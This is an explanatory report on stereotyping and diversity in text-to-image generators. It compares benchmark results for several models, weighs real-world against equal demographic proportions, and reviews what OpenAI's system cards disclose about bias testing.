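| Model | Breadth, ordinary | Scene added to prompt | Scene added as numbers | Attractiveness, ordinary | Scene added to prompt | Scene added as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.30 | 18.7 | 21.5 | 6.12 | 6.10 | 6.08 |
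| Qwen-Image | 3.48 | 25.0 | 22.1 | 6.18 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.64 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 5.41 | 4.04 | 4.12 |

FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image gained a great deal of breadth and lost almost no attractiveness, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 lost about a quarter of its attractiveness score. The real gains in breadth are probably larger than those in the table, because the ordinary figures match each generator's average for all the positive values, and the 20 narrowest values presumably started lower.

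But much of the increase follows from the design. If the ten ordinary pictures have a breadth of 3.3 and each of the 20 added scenes comes out as requested, different from all the others, the whole set has a breadth of about 23, close to what the researchers found. The result therefore shows that these generators draw a narrow range of scenes by default but can draw many others when told to.

The generators sometimes kept some of their defaults. When FLUX.2 received the added scene as text, its pictures of achievement and power more often kept formal or luxurious details, even when the scene was an ordinary home. The numerical method reduced this. Its advantage in breadth was also slightly larger for longer prompts, but these averaged fewer than six words, so the researchers treat this finding as preliminary.

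Nobody checked whether viewers would recognise the new pictures as representing success. A picture of a family celebrating at home could just as easily represent a birthday, and attractiveness ratings would not reveal this problem.

### Real shares, equal shares or the user's purpose

A technique for changing who appears in generated pictures still needs a target. *LightFair* (2025) describes a method that can aim at any ratio but doesn't determine which ratio is better. Stable Diffusion drew nine male doctors for every female one. The researchers set targets of seven men to three women and then three men to seven women, and report that the method can be used for both.

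*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes studies that aim for equal shares of each group from those that aim to match real-world shares. Generators often miss both targets. In one 2023 study it cites, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. The survey also criticizes most studies for treating any gap as a failure. A generator that drew men and women equally often would still produce between 18 and 32 women in most sets of 50 pictures, so a set with 20 women does not show that the generator is biased.

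The argument for matching real shares is that a picture of a doctor or a Mexican seems to imply something about doctors or Mexicans, and the implication should be true. This target would also have prevented Google's embarrassment over images of Black soldiers in the German army of 1943, because very few of its soldiers were Black. But it reproduces existing inequality. If one software developer in five is a woman, four pictures in five will show a man. It also requires choosing a population, since doctors in one country may look quite different from doctors worldwide, and figures are unavailable for many clothes and settings.

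Showing groups in equal shares requires no statistics and gives every group the same visibility. This makes some sense for men and women in a profession, but much less for nationality. As Dehdashtian and colleagues pointed out, an even split between Iranians with and without turbans would be absurd.

In Sim and colleagues' survey, 44% of participants preferred real proportions, 32% preferred equal numbers, 18% said it didn't matter, and about 1% wanted exaggerated differences. Most women who had just seen only pictures of objects preferred real proportions, but women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures leaned towards equal numbers. Men preferred real proportions whatever they had seen. The participants were Americans answering questions about gender and jobs, so the survey doesn't show what Mexicans want from pictures of Mexico.

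The right proportions can depend on what the user wants the images for. Someone illustrating a report on who works in hospitals needs the real proportions, while someone making a recruitment poster may want equal numbers. A poster for a mariachi festival should probably have sombreros. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets users choose a target, such as equal shares or the proportions in the United States or the world. A language model then turns "a doctor" into separate prompts for doctors with light, medium and dark skin, and Stable Diffusion generates the images in the chosen proportions. After the Gemini episode, the data-visualisation site FlowingData had asked whether anybody had combined image models with population data to find a middle ground between stereotypes and forced diversity.

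Letting users choose helps only those who know they can, so the default still matters. For nationality, the best default seems to be matching real proportions for the context, although very small minorities need more than their real share. Where no figures exist, developers can at least avoid repeating one garment or setting in every picture. For an idea such as success, the practical aim is a wider range of scenes that people still recognise as success.

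### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says there is no single correct balance of characteristics such as gender or race. When a prompt leaves details open, OpenAI wants its model to consider the context and show a range of possibilities, without always defaulting to the most common kind of person. The company hopes eventually to adapt such pictures to the user's location, much as Firefly did with its flags. Users can also name the characteristics they want or change their personal settings.

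The company tested the new model against DALL-E 3 with prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", generating 20 images for each prompt.

| Test | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| People who were men | 86% | 79% |
| People classified as White | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Pictures with the expected characteristics when context settles them | 92% | 97% |

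The newer model did better on every measure, but more than half of the prompts still produced the same gender 20 times in a row. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman each time, fewer than 1% of prompts would have given such a result. Many prompts must therefore have produced almost only men, with the women concentrated in the others.

The last row of the table covers the kind of mistake that Gemini made. Its test prompts included "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". A high score means that the people had the expected race, so a picture of an Indian person could score well even if it was full of clichés. None of the tests covered clothes, houses or other national symbols.

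OpenAI's later safety reports contain no comparable results. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* concentrate on whether the filters stop pictures that break the company's rules, such as sexual, violent or extremist ones, and on biological and other severe risks. A stereotyped image, such as a man in a sombrero, doesn't break these rules. OpenAI may still test for stereotypes internally, but outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the 2025 improvements lasted.

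Images 2.0 also introduced a "thinking" mode that can search the web before drawing and make several pictures from one prompt. In principle, it could look up who served in an army, as Wan and colleagues' method does, or respond to a request for a Mexican person with pictures of four quite different people. OpenAI reports tests of how well this mode avoids making forbidden pictures, but no tests of whether it shows more varied people or more accurate historical scenes.
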